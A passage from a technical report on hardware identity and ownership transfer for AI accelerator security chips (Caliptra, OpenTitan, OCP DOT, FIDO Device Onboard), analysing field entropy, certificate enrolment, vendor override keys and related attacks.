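The command in step 2 does not contain the random bits, which implies that the chip draws them from its own random-number generator and the operator never sees them. That would stop an operator from recording the bits and using them to build a software copy of the chip. It also makes the quality of the generator important, and the generator's physical noise source is one of the parts without a public design.

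Step 7 requires authorisation because, according to CHIPS Alliance, an attacker could otherwise install a false certificate, overwrite a legitimate one or wear out the memory by writing to it repeatedly. Caliptra therefore keeps separate credentials for the vendor, owner and tenant, each with its own rights. It does not require authorisation for a CSR, so anyone who can send the chip commands can ask for one. This means an outside endorser could collect and sign CSRs without any right to change what the chip stores.

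### How much field entropy hides

The operator in step 2 has to decide how many slots to burn. The Caliptra specification describes four slots of 8 bytes each, and the boot code also divides field entropy into four partitions, 256 bits in total. Another passage of the specification describes two 16-byte slots. The total is the same, but each slot would provide twice as many bits of entropy.

An attacker who copied the UDS at the factory and knows the scrambling key, which all chips of one class share, can calculate C₁. For each possible value of the field entropy, the attacker can then calculate C₂ and the LDevID key pair, and compare the public key with the one in the chip's LDevID certificate. If they match, the attacker has the chip's LDevID private key.

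One slot has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. On average, the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. The last column is based on a trillion guesses a second, an illustrative rate for a large cluster.

| Slots burned together | Unknown bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | Immediate |
| One | 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 107 days |
| Two | 128 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ years |
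| Four | 256 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ | 2 × 10⁵⁷ years |

Burning one slot would stop most thieves, but perhaps not a government that wanted to impersonate a particular accelerator. Under Caliptra's threat model, a cryptographic algorithm with less than 128 bits of security is assumed to provide none. By that standard, an operator should burn at least two slots.

It should also burn the slots together, before a single restart. If it burns one, restarts, and later burns another, an attacker who sees the LDevID certificate after each restart can search for the first 64 bits, then use the result to search for the next 64. The two searches take about twice the work of searching for one slot, whereas searching for both slots at once would take 2⁶⁴ times as much. This follows from the derivation formula, in which only the newly burned bits change from one LDevID to the next.

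Burning two slots at a time allows only two renewals. CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to find all the slots free, or even any, and describes field entropy as mainly a feature for buyers of new parts. A chip with no slots left still has a working LDevID, but the new buyer cannot renew it. The boot code has a command that wipes the UDS or individual entropy slots, for use when a chip changes hands or goes out of service.

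### Chips that arrive without a vendor certificate

The enrolment above began with the vendor's certificate, but Caliptra's designers also provide for chips without one. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of 2025 workshop slides by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes three arrangements for the IDevID, which differ in who works with the chip at the factory and who signs.

| Arrangement | Who installs the UDS and collects the CSR | Who certifies the IDevID | State on delivery |
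|---|---|---|---|
| In-house: vendor and owner are the same company | The owner | The owner, at once or later from a secure database | The owner runs the whole process |
| Made to order: a vendor builds for one owner | The vendor, which sends the CSR securely to the owner | The owner, when the chip arrives | UDS installed, no IDevID certificate |
| Open market | The vendor | The vendor | Complete except for field entropy |

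Made-to-order chips come closest to not needing the vendor's signature. The owner signs the chip's first certificate, and there is no vendor root key whose theft could undermine it. A regulator or inspector could in principle sign instead of the owner, which a later section examines.

The vendor's word still matters, though, because the vendor collects the CSR. Caliptra exports the IDevID's CSR only while the chip is in its manufacturing state. Fuses record the chip's state, and the chip cannot return to an earlier one. By the time the accelerator reaches the owner, it can no longer produce a new IDevID CSR, so the owner has to use the file the vendor sent.

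To check that the chip and the file belong together, the owner can first compare the IDevID public key that Caliptra's firmware returns on request with the key in the file. The owner can then request an attestation report with a fresh nonce and check that its certificate chain begins with that key. A valid answer shows that the responding device can use keys derived from the right UDS. It does not show that the vendor has no copy of the UDS, or that every entry in the file came from a real chip.

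In Caliptra 1, someone on the factory network could replace a chip's certificate signing request (CSR) with their own on its way to the signer and receive a certificate for it. Caliptra 2's boot code adds an HMAC to each CSR, calculated with a vendor secret in the chip, so a CSR substituted by someone without that secret would fail the check.

HMAC uses the same secret to create a code and to check it. An owner without the secret has to rely on the vendor to check the code, and anyone with the secret can forge a request. HMAC therefore protects the vendor and owner against third parties, but it doesn't protect the owner against the vendor.

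CHIPS Alliance's slot documentation doesn't quite fit these chips either. It is written for chips whose slot 0 the vendor has already filled, and the first attestation uses that slot. An owner of made-to-order chips would have to adapt that sequence.

The in-house arrangement suits companies such as Google and Microsoft, which design accelerators for their own data centres. Removing the outside vendor helps the company more than anyone else, because an outsider who wants to check such a chip depends on that one company for the design, the factory records and access to the machine.

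### OpenTitan's two identities

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* more explicitly divides a chip's identity between its maker, called the silicon creator, and its owner, called the silicon owner, and specifies a key for each.

The Creator Identity corresponds roughly to Caliptra's IDevID. Under OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the chip can acquire it only at manufacture. The creator's certificate authority normally signs for it. The certificate covers the hardware and the first two boot stages, both of which the creator controls. The chip derives the private key only when it needs to sign a new certificate for the owner's key, not on an ordinary start.

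The Owner Identity is created from random data generated when the chip passes to an owner. The Creator Identity signs its certificate, and the owner can have its own certificate authority sign as well. The owner's verifiers can then use the owner's root key, much as they would with a certificate on Caliptra's LDevID.

OpenTitan keeps the random data in rewritable flash memory, so successive owners don't use up a fixed supply of fuses as they do with the LDevID. But unlike the LDevID, which is independent of all firmware, the Owner Identity also depends on the owner's first boot program. The chip generates a new Owner Identity if the owner changes the value that ties keys to that program.

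OpenTitan also offers an alternative to the creator's certificate authority, in which the chip signs its own Creator Identity certificate. A self-signed certificate doesn't link the key to a genuine chip, so the owner looks up the public key in a registry of genuine devices.

This makes it easier to revoke a single device, and to replace a certificate after an emergency update to the creator's firmware. But the registry must accept entries only from authenticated parties, and owners need a secure way to confirm that they are talking to the real registry. OpenTitan concedes that trusting the registry is no different from trusting the creator's certificate authority.

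An independent body could run the registry, which would stop the creator from quietly altering old entries. But each chip's first entry would still have to come from someone who was present when the chip acquired its key, currently the creator. OpenTitan's certificate format also allows the owner's certificate authority to issue the Creator Identity certificate, as with Caliptra's made-to-order chips, but this has the same problem.

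### What the signer needs besides the vendor's certificate

Under the Open Compute Project's draft, a PKI owner still relies on the vendor's infrastructure when it issues a certificate. With made-to-order chips, the vendor's certificate is not strictly necessary, but the owner relies on the vendor's list of requests. In both cases, the vendor or its factory supplies the first link between a key and a chip.

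The CHIPS Alliance specification is stricter about this link than the draft. It states that the IDevID "cannot be the only signal" when an owner decides whether to trust a new LDevID, because an attacker may have obtained the UDS before the chip arrived. Field entropy is meant to defeat this attacker.

An attacker who has stolen the chip's UDS can derive the IDevID and make up any field entropy. It can then calculate the matching LDevID, sign a certificate for it with the IDevID, and derive alias keys for whatever firmware the owner expects. When the owner sends a nonce and asks for an envelope-signed CSR, the attacker can return one in which every signature is valid. The envelope prevents a laptop from impersonating the chip only if the laptop doesn't have the UDS, because every key that could sign the envelope is derived from that secret.

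If the owner accepts the forgery, it will certify the attacker's LDevID instead of the chip's. The defence therefore works only if the attacker "cannot fully impersonate the part" during enrolment. The specification requires an enrolment process that can resist a remote attacker who intercepts the connection, but it doesn't prescribe how to build one.

An operator with physical control of an accelerator can gather extra evidence of its identity. It can cable the accelerator to a test bench with no path to an outside network, confirm that the answers stop when it removes the power, and compare serial numbers with the delivery records. These checks would not detect a chip that the factory had altered, but they make it hard to pass off a remote computer's answer as the chip's. An outside endorser that enrols chips over the internet has only the messages it receives, which travel over a connection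 the operator controls.

Enrolment through the maker's identity is standard practice elsewhere. *BRSKI-AE* (von Oheimb, 2025), an IETF standard for adding devices to a network, describes how a device uses its factory-installed IDevID to authenticate itself both to a service that the manufacturer authorises and to the buyer's network before it obtains an LDevID from the buyer's PKI. Caliptra's reliance on the vendor at enrolment is therefore normal, and a better draft would not remove it.

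After enrolment, the owner can stop relying on the IDevID. CHIPS Alliance advises the owner to reject any other LDevID that the IDevID signs for, unless the chip goes through the full enrolment process again. The LDevID certificate has no revocation service of its own, so the owner should keep a list of accepted certificates or revoke an authority further up the chain. Repairs remain a weakness, because if a chip goes back to the vendor after the owner has burned its entropy, someone who reads the fuses there gets both the UDS and the entropy.

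Because the operator's certificate doesn't depend on the vendor's after enrolment, it also stays valid when the vendor's is revoked. Suppose a thief used the vendor's stolen signing key to certify a fake device, which the operator then enrolled. When the vendor discovers the theft and revokes the false certificate, verifiers that check only the operator's root key will still accept the fake. OpenTitan expects owners to record which Owner Identity belongs to which Creator Identity, so that they can act on the creator's revocations. An outside endorser would need the same record for every accelerator it signed for, and would have to monitor the vendor's revocation notices for as long as its own certificates were in use.

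## How does an OpenTitan chip pass to a new owner?

The owner of an OpenTitan chip decides which firmware the chip runs and can pass that power to a named buyer without asking the manufacturer. The chip then gets a new identity as an owned device but keeps the identity it received at the factory. The manufacturer still controls the code that enforces these rules and, in some circumstances, can unlock a chip that someone else owns.

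OpenTitan describes the procedure for ownership transfer in a document it still labels a draft. The document gives two examples of when a transfer might happen, which are the resale of used equipment and a move between parts of one organisation that have separate security arrangements.

### Why one owner needs several keys

The chip stores the owner's public keys and settings in a 2,048-byte block called the owner configuration. The owner keeps the matching private keys, each of which has a different purpose.

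| Key | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Owner key | The owner configuration, which lists the other keys |
| Unlock key | The command that opens the chip to a new configuration |
| Activate key | The command that makes a new configuration final |
| Application keys | The owner's firmware |

Because the keys are separate, an owner can protect each one according to the damage its theft would cause. For example, a company can keep its owner key offline, in a device that signs only when several people approve, and its activate key on a connected server. Someone who steals an application key can sign firmware for the company's chips but can't transfer them to a new owner. A stolen unlock key is more dangerous because it can unlock a chip for any buyer unless the owner has restricted the key's use.

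An owner can also have different application keys, labeled for production, development or testing. The chip mixes the label into the keys that encrypt stored data, so test firmware cannot read data that production firmware encrypted.

### The five ownership states

The ROM extension, the chip's second boot stage, enforces the transfer rules. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, it also checks the owner's firmware, and the silicon creator must sign any update to the ROM extension after manufacture. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* defines the silicon creator as the company or group of companies that manufactures, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity.

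To change ownership, someone leaves a signed command in the chip's memory and restarts the chip. The ROM extension handles the command before any of the owner's firmware runs, and its response depends on which of five states the chip is in.

| State | Whose configuration the chip accepts |
|---|---|
| LockedOwner | Normally nobody's; the chip has an owner and is in ordinary use |
| UnlockedSelf | The current owner's, for a change of settings or keys |
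| UnlockedEndorsed | That of one buyer, whom the current owner has named |
| UnlockedAny | Anyone's |
| Recovery | Nobody's, until the silicon creator intervenes |

The chip has two memory pages for owner configurations. Normally, both hold the same configuration, one as a backup. During a sale, page 0 holds the seller's configuration and page 1 the buyer's. The flash memory for firmware also has two halves, A and B, so the chip can try the buyer's firmware while keeping the seller's.

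### One sale, command by command

Suppose a cloud company sells a used server with an OpenTitan chip to a university. The company's firmware is in half A, and its settings allow the unlock key to start a transfer. The university has created its own keys and sent the company the public owner key.

1. The company prepares an unlock command that names the university's owner key, and signs it with its unlock key. After a restart, the ROM extension checks the command, stores a hash of the university's key and puts the chip in UnlockedEndorsed.
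2. The company delivers the server.
3. The university writes its configuration to page 1, signed with its owner key, and restarts the chip. The ROM extension accepts the configuration only if it comes from the owner the company named. It then sets up half B of the flash as the university has asked.
4. The university writes its firmware to half B, signed with one of its application keys, and requests a start from that half.
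5. If the firmware starts, the university sends an activate command signed with its activate key. After another restart, the ROM extension copies the university's configuration to page 0, makes half B the main one and returns the chip to LockedOwner.

Both the unlock and activate commands contain a random 64-bit number, the ownership nonce, which must match the one stored in the chip. The chip picks a new nonce after each successful command, so nobody can reuse an old one. For example, a technician who kept a copy of the unlock command from a sale that fell through couldn't use it to unlock the chip again. The commands also contain the chip's identification number, so a command for one chip doesn't work on another.

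If half B has no valid firmware in step 4, the chip starts the company's firmware from half A under the company's settings. The university can then correct its configuration or firmware and try again.

This fallback also leaves the seller with some power over the chip until the buyer activates. In OpenTitan's published firmware, *ownership.c* accepts application keys from both pages while the chip is unlocked, so the seller could still run its own code on it. The seller can also cancel the sale, because *ownership_unlock.c* accepts a cancellation signed with the unlock key in page 0, which is still the seller's at this stage. The seller could sign a cancellation before delivery, since the nonce doesn't change again until the next successful command. Someone would still have to get the cancellation to the chip, so a buyer with sole access faces little risk if it activates promptly.

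In step 3, the university has the chip, but the chip still runs the company's firmware. The university needs that firmware to write its own configuration. It may instead be able to use rescue mode, a part of the ROM extension for repairing a chip with damaged flash, because the code leaves page 1 writable in that mode. But the current owner's configuration controls which rescue commands work, so a buyer should ask before delivery which ones are allowed.

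The seller should erase its secrets before shipping the chip. According to the draft, activation erases the half of the flash that held the previous owner's firmware, but the command's definition marks the option to erase it as "currently unimplemented". Under *Ownership Transfer*, an older OpenTitan specification, the owner wipes any secrets before unlocking the chip, which remains the safer practice.

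### Selling to anyone, or to no one

A seller who doesn't yet know the buyer can unlock the chip to UnlockedAny instead. The remaining steps are the same, but the chip has no stored hash to compare with the new owner's key, so anyone who gets hold of it in transit can install a configuration and become its owner. In an endorsed sale, a thief who stole the server couldn't take over its OpenTitan chip without the university's private owner key.

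An owner can also restrict what its unlock key can do, by choosing one of four update modes in its configuration.

| Update mode | What the unlock key can start | Can the owner update without unlocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | An update or either kind of transfer | No |
| Self | An update only | No |
| NewVersion | Nothing | Yes, with a higher version number |
| SelfVersion | An update only | Yes, with a higher version number |

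The last two modes suit an owner with many chips in the field, because the owner can send them all a new configuration without unlocking each one first. A chip accepts the new configuration only if it is signed with the same owner key. SelfVersion also lets the owner return to a lower version number, but only after unlocking the chip.

A transfer can start only in Open mode. The other modes protect against a stolen unlock key, but they probably don't stop the owner from selling the chip. The update mode is a field in the configuration, so an owner with its owner key should be able to switch the chip back to Open first. A permanent restriction has to be set at the factory. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* allows a product to support either repeated transfers or a single, permanent one. The older specification also allows a fixed owner, with transfer disabled.

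### What changes in the chip's identity

A transfer replaces the chip's Owner Identity but not the Creator Identity it received at the factory. The reason lies in how the chip derives the two. In simplified form, it calculates three keys in turn, following the DICE pattern:

- K₁ = KDF(factory root key, values from the hardware, boot code and fuses)
- K₂ = KDF(K₁, a factory seed, hash of the ROM extension)
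- K₃ = KDF(K₂, owner secret, hash of the owner's configuration and firmware)

The Creator Identity comes from K₁ and the Owner Identity from K₃. During a transfer, the ROM extension replaces the owner secret with a new random value, and the buyer installs its own configuration and firmware. The secret, configuration and firmware all go into K₃, but not into K₁ or K₂.

Once the university has taken over, the chip can no longer sign with the Owner Identity it had under the cloud company. Any certificate the company issued for that identity is still correctly signed, but the chip no longer has the matching key. Even if the university sold the chip back and the company reinstalled its old configuration and firmware, the chip would not regain its old identity, because the owner secret would be different. The company would have to enrol the chip again.

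The Creator Identity lets a buyer trace the chip back to the factory, and lets an inspector recognise the same chip before and after a sale. But OpenTitan warns that if an owner updates the ROM extension in the field, this may invalidate the Creator Identity and its certificate. Unless there is a shared registry of devices, the next buyer then has to trust the Creator Identity certificate that the seller provides, which is weak assurance when the seller is a stranger.

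A chip may not be able to prove much while it is between owners. Under the older specification, an unlocked chip reports that it is unlocked and doesn't attest to any owner. Before starting the next stage, the ROM extension also turns off the circuit that derives keys. The current draft doesn't repeat these rules, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a chip between owners follows them.

### The powers the manufacturer keeps

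According to the draft, owners can transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". An ordinary sale does not require the manufacturer's assistance. In the example, the company and the university signed everything, and neither had to contact the manufacturer. It is harder to accept that owners can transfer chips without interference.

The transfer procedure depends on the ROM extension, which the silicon creator signs. A dishonest creator could sign a version that ignored the nonce, accepted a configuration from someone the owner never named, or gave a new owner a secret the creator already knew. The creator would still need a way to load that version onto the chip, and the owner could detect the change through attestation. The hash of the ROM extension goes into K₂ and so affects the Owner Identity, which means the owner's certificate would no longer match the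 chip after the update.

The owner's stored data has less protection. The chip derives the keys that encrypt this data in a separate chain, which uses a value chosen by the ROM extension instead of the ROM extension's hash. The owner can therefore still read the data after a legitimate update. But a hostile ROM extension could probably derive the same keys by using the same value, since it can also read the owner secret.

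Under the published code, the silicon creator could unlock a chip and name a new owner without the current owner's consent. The creator has a recovery key, which OpenTitan's *Software APIs* describes as a way to rescue a chip with no valid owner. But if a chip has an owner and is in Open mode, *ownership_unlock.c* accepts a transfer command signed with either the owner's unlock key or this recovery key. The creator would also need access to the chip and its current nonce.

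The developers evidently knew of the problem, because a note in the code describes a planned control over whether the recovery key works here. Later versions may therefore differ. The older specification let the creator endorse a buyer but ruled out the creator unlocking a chip that had an owner.

In the published code, an owner can avoid the risk by choosing another update mode. In the Self, NewVersion and SelfVersion modes, the code rejects transfer commands before it checks who signed them, so the recovery key doesn't work either. An owner could therefore keep its chips in Self mode and switch a chip to Open only when that chip has a buyer.

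The owner does need the creator's help if a chip enters Recovery. This can happen when the ROM extension finds at startup that both copies of the owner configuration are invalid, for example because the memory is damaged. The chip then accepts an unlock command only if the recovery key has signed it. The backup copy should make this rare, but if the creator has closed or refuses to help, the owner can't bring the chip back into service.

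The creator also holds a secret code, different for each chip, that turns on full debugging so that it can examine faulty chips. Before debugging turns on, the hardware erases the owner's flash, and the chip derives different keys in the debugging state, so the creator can't use this route to impersonate the owner or decrypt its data. A product can also leave the factory in a state that permanently rules out this kind of debugging. Anyone who can send the right command can permanently scrap a chip, without a secret code or the owner's consent.

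How much these powers matter depends on who counts as the silicon creator. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the public keys used to check the first updatable boot code go into one-time-programmable memory at the factory. The memory has room for four keys of each of two signature types, and one slot of each type is for testing and repair. The silicon creator may control the remaining slots, or owners may control them and act "as effective Silicon Creators".

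A large buyer could have its own keys in every chip it orders and sign the ROM extension itself. The factory then locks this memory, so a key can later be revoked but not replaced. If the cloud company in the example had ordered its chips this way, its keys would stay in the server after the sale. The university would own the chip, but the company could still sign new versions of the code that checks the university's firmware.

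### Where the first owner comes from

Each transfer in the draft starts with a chip that already has an owner, and the draft doesn't explain how a chip gets its first owner. In the older specification, a customer who has commissioned the chips prepares a file with its public keys, and the creator assigns ownership to that customer immediately after manufacture. OpenTitan also allows the owner's secrets to be installed either at the factory or during a later transfer in the field.

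The published code also gives the creator a way to change the owner's configuration without the transfer procedure. Each time the chip starts, the ROM extension calls a function that can install or update an owner configuration. This function does nothing by default, but the creator can supply a working version for a particular product. The developers describe it as a temporary measure and say they will remove it or restrict it to Recovery once they settle on a default configuration. A buyer should ask to see the source code of the ROM extension in its own chips, since the public version may not match it.

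In either case, the first owner depends on the creator in a way that later owners don't. Even under the older specification, a seller could endorse a buyer without involving the creator. The seller could also return an unlocked chip to the creator, which could later endorse a buyer without contacting the seller again. Creators were expected to endorse new owners only rarely, though. The current draft describes no endorsement by the creator, and it lets a seller unlock a chip without endorsing any buyer.

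There is little evidence that real chips use the procedure. According to a comment in *ownership.c*, the temporary function exists partly to install owner configurations on "pre-existing silicon". The developers therefore had physical chips that needed these configurations, but the comment doesn't identify the chips, mention a sale from one owner to another, or show whether the OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks supports transfer. A manufacturer can disable transfer or allow it only once, so a buyer of a product with a genuine OpenTitan chip still needs to check that product's settings.

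## How does a Caliptra accelerator change owner, and what power does the vendor keep?

The owner of an accelerator with Caliptra can refuse the chip vendor's firmware but can't replace it with its own, because Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both. The owner can also give up ownership without asking the vendor, but unlike an OpenTitan owner, it can't choose the next owner. The chip becomes unowned, and the next party to install a key takes it over. In the standard design, the vendor keeps a key that can return the chip to this unowned state without the owner's consent.

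### Two signatures on the same firmware

When the chip powers up, Caliptra reads the owner's public key from the firmware image and checks the vendor's and owner's signatures on the image. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra then keeps the owner key in memory until the next power-up and requires both signatures on any update it installs before then.

If the owner's public key simply arrives with the firmware, anyone with a copy of vendor-signed firmware could add their own key, sign the image and load it. To prevent this, the chip can store a hash of the owner's list of public keys in its fuses and pass it to Caliptra. Caliptra then refuses to start firmware unless both the vendor and the holder of a listed key have signed it. The owner can switch to another key on the list without changing the fuses.

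If the chip supplies no hash, the owner's signature mainly helps a remote verifier. The FMC alias key's certificate records the owner key, so the verifier can see whose key the chip accepted. An owner can refuse to give work to a chip with the wrong key but can't stop that chip from starting.

A fused hash lets the owner withhold its signature from an update it distrusts and stay on the old version. But if the owner finds a bug in Caliptra's firmware, it can't run its own fix until the vendor signs it, even with an open licence.

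Fuses are also permanent. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a blog post on reusing data-centre hardware, argues that keys burned into fuses tie a machine to one owner, so usable hardware ends up as waste. It promotes storing the owner's key in a way that a later owner can undo.

### Two keys and four states

Hillier and Zhang, two engineers at NVIDIA, wrote the Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer specification. It adds an owner's signature on top of any vendor signature and doesn't change how the vendor signs. The owner has two key pairs and installs the public halves in the chip:

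- **The code authentication key**, or code key, checks the owner's signature on firmware.
- **The locking authorization key**, or locking key, checks commands that change the code key or release the chip.

The chip can be in one of four states.

| State | Owner's keys in force | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized | None; the chip relies on the vendor's keys | No change |
| Volatile | Code key | The chip forgets the key and returns to Uninitialized |
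| Locked | Code key and locking key | No change |
| Disabled | Locking key only | No change |

Volatile suits an operator that checks every chip by attestation before giving it work and whose servers have a separate security chip to supply the code key after each power cut. Locked suits an owner that wants its keys to persist, for example because it ships machines to places it doesn't control. Disabled suits an owner that is content with the vendor's signature but doesn't want anyone else to claim the chip.

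These commands move the chip between states or repair its record of who owns it:

| Command | Effect | Required authority |
|---|---|---|
| DOT_INSTALL | Uninitialized to Volatile | None |
| DOT_LOCK | Volatile to Locked | The new locking key |
| DOT_ROTATE | Stays Locked, with a new code key | The locking key |
| DOT_UNLOCK | Locked to Volatile, or Disabled to Uninitialized | The locking key |
| DOT_DISABLE | Uninitialized to Disabled | The new locking key |
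| DOT_OVERRIDE | Locked or Disabled to Uninitialized | The vendor's key |
| DOT_RECOVERY | Restores a damaged ownership record | A valid backup of the record |

Two further commands do not change the state. DOT_GET_INFO returns the current state and hashes of the owner's keys, and DOT_UNLOCK_CHALLENGE returns the value that the owner or vendor must sign to release the chip.

### One accelerator, two owners

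Suppose the cloud company that sold the university a server now buys an accelerator, uses it for some years and sells that to the university too. Under the specification, the accelerator goes through these steps:

1. **Install.** The management controller on the company's server board sends the company's code key. Nobody has to sign this command. The chip will not accept another code key until it has returned to Uninitialized.
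2. **Lock.** The controller sends the code key again, together with the locking key and a signature made with the private locking key. The chip checks that the code key is the one already in use. The signature shows that the company has the private half of the locking key, so it can't lock the chip by accident with a key it is unable to use.
3. **Rotate.** The company later retires its code key. It signs a new one with the locking key, and the chip makes the switch while staying in Locked.
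4. **Unlock.** The company requests a challenge, signs it on an offline machine and returns the signature. The chip erases the locking key and moves the code key to temporary memory.
5. **Resale.** The company cuts the power, which erases the code key, and ships the accelerator. The university then installs and locks its own keys.

The company never needs to learn the university's key, and neither contacts the vendor. The accelerator has no owner from the power cut until the university's first command.

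In step 2, the owner chooses whether the chip's challenge in step 4 will be a random number, an identifier unique to the chip or a fixed value. With a fixed value, the owner could sign once and unlock every chip that has the same locking key, which is convenient when retiring a whole data centre. But anyone who copied that signature could unlock the chips still in service. OpenTitan avoids this risk by requiring a fresh nonce in every transfer command.

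Rotation has a similar weakness because the locking key's signature in DOT_ROTATE covers only the new code key. If the company rotates from key A to key B, and then to key C because someone has stolen B, the thief could replay the first rotation command to bring B back. Hillier and Zhang only outline each command, so a chip designer could add a nonce to prevent this replay.

A transfer should also reset the minimum firmware version to the vendor's baseline, because Hillier and Zhang regard that minimum as the owner's policy. The university would then need to set its own minimum in the install command, or its accelerator might accept old firmware with known flaws. No one could lower a minimum that the company had burned into fuses.

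### A record in flash and a count in fuses

The Caliptra project is building this scheme into its subsystem mode, in which the second processor, the MCU, manages the chip's firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, a manual at revision 0.9, describes it. An accelerator with Caliptra in passive mode can still have an owner key hash in its fuses, but its vendor would have to build ownership transfer separately.

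A chip in the Locked state has to remember the owner's keys without power. Caliptra keeps them in a record in ordinary flash memory, which the design assumes an attacker can read and change. To make tampering detectable, the chip attaches a tag to the record:

- Kₙ = KDF(chip secret, n)
- tag = HMAC-SHA-512(Kₙ, record)

Here n is the number of fuses the chip has burned in a dedicated row. Each lock or unlock burns one more. The chip is Uninitialized or Volatile when n is even, and Locked or Disabled when n is odd.

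In the example, the accelerator's n starts at 0. When the company locks it, the MCU's firmware makes a record, tags it with K₁ and writes two copies to flash. The chip restarts, and its early boot code checks the record, burns the first fuse and restarts the chip again. Now n is 1, and the chip derives K₁ at every start to check the record. Unlocking burns the second fuse, and the university's lock burns the third.

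If someone then copied the company's old record back into flash, the chip would check it with K₃ and reject it. It would also reject a record from another accelerator, because that accelerator has a different chip secret. CHIPS Alliance's design therefore doesn't need secure storage for the keys, as long as the fuses and the chip secret remain secure.

Caliptra's list of ownership commands has no equivalent of DOT_ROTATE. A rotation that burned no fuse would be hard to protect, because the old and new records would both match K₁. Anyone who could write to the flash could then restore the old one. A company that wanted a new code key could unlock and lock again, which would burn two fuses.

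The manual is inconsistent about the Volatile state. In its ownership chapter, the boot code passes the installed code key to Caliptra. In its description of the boot sequence, the boot code uses the fused owner key hash instead, which would mean that a temporary code key doesn't control Caliptra's firmware. In both passages, the code key replaces any fused hash in the Locked state. So a fused hash doesn't protect an accelerator if ownership transfer is active but nobody has locked a key. Someone who could send the accelerator commands might install and lock a different key, and Caliptra would use that key instead.

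### When the fuses or the record run out

The recommended layout has 256 fuses for counting changes, enough for 128 cycles of locking and unlocking. The manual also gives an example in which 128 fuses allow 256 changes, but that contradicts its own rule of one fuse per change. Resale alone would not use up the fuses, but a cloud company that locked its accelerators for a new tenant every day would do so in 128 days, so the Volatile state is better for short leases.

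The counting rule implies that the accelerator ends up unlocked after its 256th and last change, because the count is then even. It can still take a temporary code key after each power-up, but nobody can lock it again. If a designer chose an odd number of fuses, the last change would lock the chip permanently, and even the vendor's override would fail because it has to burn a fuse. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to monitor the count and keep some fuses in reserve for recovery.

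Losing the record is more likely. If the count is odd and neither copy in flash passes the check, the chip doesn't start normally. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, which covers repair over a control bus on the server board, describes two remedies. The management controller can supply a backup of the record, which the chip checks against the current count before writing it to flash. This keeps the same owner and burns no fuse. Without a backup, the vendor can wipe the ownership with an override. Both remedies work over this bus only if the platform has explicitly enabled them.

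An owner should therefore copy the record each time it locks a chip. The copy contains only public keys and a tag, so a thief gains little from it. But each copy works on only one accelerator, so a company with ten thousand accelerators needs a separate backup for each.

### Why the first key wins

Security engineers call this arrangement trust on first use, because the chip accepts the first key it receives and requires authorisation only after that. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) describes an older alternative from the same community, in which the chip stores a "designated successor" named by its current owner and rejects everyone else. OpenTitan's endorsed sale works in much the same way.

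Hillier and Zhang rejected signed transfers because, they argue, these cause serious logistical difficulty for vendors and owners in a large data centre, above all when machines first arrive and when they leave service. A vendor would have to authorise each first owner, and each seller would have to authorise its buyer. CHIPS Alliance makes the same point about refurbished servers, whose old and new owners should not need to "handshake".

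The cost is that an attacker may get there first. Hillier and Zhang leave physical attacks out of scope and list several others:

- Someone intercepts chips in transit and locks them with their own keys, so the buyer's firmware won't run.
- The interceptor also installs firmware signed with those keys, which stays on the chip after delivery.
- A compromised management controller, or a malicious tenant on the host computer, installs and locks a key.
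- In the Volatile state, an attacker supplies a code key after power-up before the owner's security chip does.

On Caliptra, the vendor's signature limits the second attack. The interceptor can't write new firmware for Caliptra itself, but could load an old vendor-signed version with a known flaw. Firmware that the vendor doesn't sign lacks this protection, and Hillier and Zhang allow for devices on which only the owner signs some components.

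Hillier and Zhang's main defence is attestation, in which they recommend that chips report both owner keys, the current state, the keys that authenticated the running firmware, and measurements of that firmware with the owner's signatures. A buyer who checks these on arrival should notice a stranger's key. Locking the chip promptly shortens the period of risk, and the vendor's override can recover a chip that someone else has locked. They also note that any part with fuses for the buyer to burn has a similar weakness. This is a fair comparison, since an attacker who burned those fuses first would do permanent damage.

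These defences suit an operator that buys directly from the vendor and locks each accelerator in its own building, but they are weaker for a buyer at the end of a chain of resellers. Palmer and colleagues warned that attackers can install their own keys on stolen but authentic hardware and use it to impersonate a legitimate device. The stolen device still passes every check that its hardware is authentic.

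### A signed chain instead

FIDO Device Onboard 2.0, which the FIDO Alliance published in April 2026, is a protocol for connecting a new device to the server that will manage it. It keeps the signed transfers that Hillier and Zhang gave up. At manufacture, the device receives the hash of a public key. That key starts a chain of signatures in a separate file called an ownership voucher. Each owner extends the chain by signing the next owner's public key, and the device can stay switched off in its box meanwhile.

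When someone first switches the device on, it looks up the network address of its prospective owner. It accepts that owner only if the owner has the voucher and can prove that it holds the private key for the voucher's last entry. In the usual setup, the device takes no instructions from the person who installs it, so a thief can't become the owner by getting to it first.

Every seller has to know its buyer's public key and still have its own private key when it sells. The protocol makes this easier for a large buyer by letting a central purchasing office keep the owner key and authorise local sites to bring devices into service. But if a reseller goes out of business without signing the voucher, the next buyer has no valid one.

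The chain also depends on the manufacturer being honest. A dishonest manufacturer could sign two vouchers for the same device, and a device that had been switched off since it left the factory could not determine which buyer came first. The voucher also could not directly replace Hillier and Zhang's scheme. It establishes who may configure a device, but a chip vendor would still have to connect that to the key used to verify the firmware.

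### The vendor's override

Hillier and Zhang want a vendor to be able to repair a returned chip without the owner's authorisation, since the owner may have lost its locking key or made a mistake that leaves the chip impossible to unlock. This is useful for accelerators because they are expensive. The vendor therefore has its own unlocking key, and CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra's version the highest-privilege key in the system.

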